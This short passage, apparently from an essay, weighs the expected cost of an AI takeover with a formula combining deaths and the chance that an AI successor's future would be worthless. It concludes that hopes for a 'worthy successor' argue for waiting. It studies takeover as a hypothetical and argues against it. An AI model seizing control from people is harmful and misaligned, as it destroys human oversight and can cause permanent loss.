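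Let q be the chance that the successor's future would be as valuable as ours, and suppose that it would otherwise be worth nothing. The expected cost of a takeover is then

D + (1 − q) × F.

If q is 50 per cent, the expected loss includes half the value of humanity's future as well as all the deaths. A peaceful handover would avoid the deaths but leave the same doubt about the successor, and a mistake would be permanent if nobody were left to correct it. People who hope for a worthy successor therefore have a strong reason to wait until researchers can reliably tell whether an AI system has experiences, which nobody can do yet.
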